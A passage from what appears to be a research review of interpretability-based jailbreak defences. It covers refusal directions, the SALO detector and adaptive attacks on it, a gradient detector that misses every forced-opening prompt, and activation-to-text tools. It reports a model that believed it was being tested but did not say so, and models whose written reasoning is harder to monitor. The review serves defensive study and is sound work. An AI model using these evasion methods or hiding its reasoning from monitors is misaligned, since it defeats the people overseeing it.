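The jailbreaks weakened each of the first five directions in the trained model by 10% to 58%. The last five hardly responded to harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suspect that by then the model was refusing by non-linear means that their method could not detect. The training made the model more robust, but partly by moving refusal into mechanisms that researchers cannot yet read, which makes refusal harder to monitor.

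The six attacks in the main comparison did not include many-shot prompts. Ten routes to refusal should help if demonstrations work by suppressing the refusal direction. They would help much less if demonstrations make a harmful request look harmless to the model, since all ten routes presumably depend on recognising the harm first. This limit may explain why the trained Gemma 2 9B still complied with 21.5% of requests, down from 82% before training, in an attack that disguises the wording of the request.

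Robustness also depends on the attacker. For three of the six attacks, Coalson and Hong optimised the prompts against each trained model, which is a harder test than reusing old ones. Hu and colleagues went further and ran an automated search for strings that would lower SALO's score. SALO still detected 84.3% of the prompts, and the attack got a harmful answer only 7% of the time, because strings that evaded the detector tended to destroy the meaning of the request. But the search put much more weight on evasion than on getting a harmful answer, and an attacker who balanced the two better might succeed more often. The search also changed only the text after the request, where the detector's theoretical advantage is greatest.

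A detector that works well on known attacks may fail on new ones. According to Hu and colleagues, methods that read a model's hidden states or gradients (the values that training uses to adjust weights) often struggle when attackers suppress the signal these methods rely on. In their tests on Qwen2.5 7B, GradSafe, an earlier detector based on gradients, caught 99.4% of plain harmful requests but none of those with a forced opening.

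The other gap is model size. Hu and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and they say they do not yet know how the best band of layers would change in models of 70 billion or more.

### How much understanding is enough

Some researchers think a defence can be useful long before anyone can answer all five questions. Of Anthropic's filters against weapons requests, the one that uses the least compute already starts with a check on the model's activations, and it works without a theory of in-context learning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work and now prioritises research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

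One reason a defence would need to look inside a model is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the reasoning goes unwritten, a monitor has to examine the model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving safety problems directly.

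Anthropic has promising tools that translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other predicts the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the pair together to make the predicted activation as close as possible to the original, so the description has to contain a good deal of what the activation represents.

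This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the pair could in principle develop a private code. But in three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with other methods.

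A tool like this could help with separation. If it described the state of a model after a hundred swapped reviews as "labels reversed", software could compare that description with what the shop's developer wanted, without anyone knowing which heads had carried the rule. Unlike most of the methods in this section, the tool already runs on a large commercial model. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

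A developer can test a monitor on known attacks. To trust it on a pattern that nobody has tried, or on a prompt ten times longer than any in the tests, the developer needs a reason to expect that the signal will still be there. A causal account could provide that reason. Anwar and colleagues' 2024 agenda lists in-context learning among the basic features of language models that researchers need to understand better to give assurances about safety.

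SALO shows the value of knowing why a defence works. Later tokens cannot change earlier activations, so the detector should resist text added after a request. That reasoning does not cover text placed before the request, which is where a many-shot attack puts its demonstrations. Readers could not have learned this from the detection rates alone, because they are high for every attack in the table.

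Partial understanding therefore seems enough for one layer of defence among several, because an answer filter or a limit on the agent's permissions may still stop an attack that this layer misses. Claiming that a model is safe at every prompt length would require a complete account of the path by which demonstrations change the decision to refuse, though not of the whole network. In the off-by-one experiments, researchers traced most of a comparable path for a simple rule in a small model.

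The table lists the best evidence so far on each question, with the test that would do most to improve it.

| Requirement | Best evidence | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Heads that carry "add one" (Ye, Jia and Ren), and the path of the refusal signal in one-sentence prompts (Hu and colleagues) | Trace the difference between two long prompts, one with an assistant that complies and one with an assistant that refuses |
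| Separation | Mostly negative: steering disrupted ordinary learning (Ackerman and Panickssery), and the off-by-one heads also serve useful tasks (Ye, Jia and Ren) | Apply one method to harmful examples, swapped labels and useful examples in prompts of equal length |
| Control | Replacing six heads' outputs restored ordinary addition (Ye, Jia and Ren) | Change the representation of a harmful mapping and check that refusal returns while harmless learning continues |
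| Prediction | A formula that predicts crossover points at new steering strengths (Bigelow and colleagues) | Fit the constants on a few dozen demonstrations and forecast the result for thousands |
| Robustness | Refusal that survives the removal of ten directions (Coalson and Hong), and a detector that withstood one adaptive attack (Hu and colleagues) | Let people who know the defence attack a large current model with many-shot prompts |
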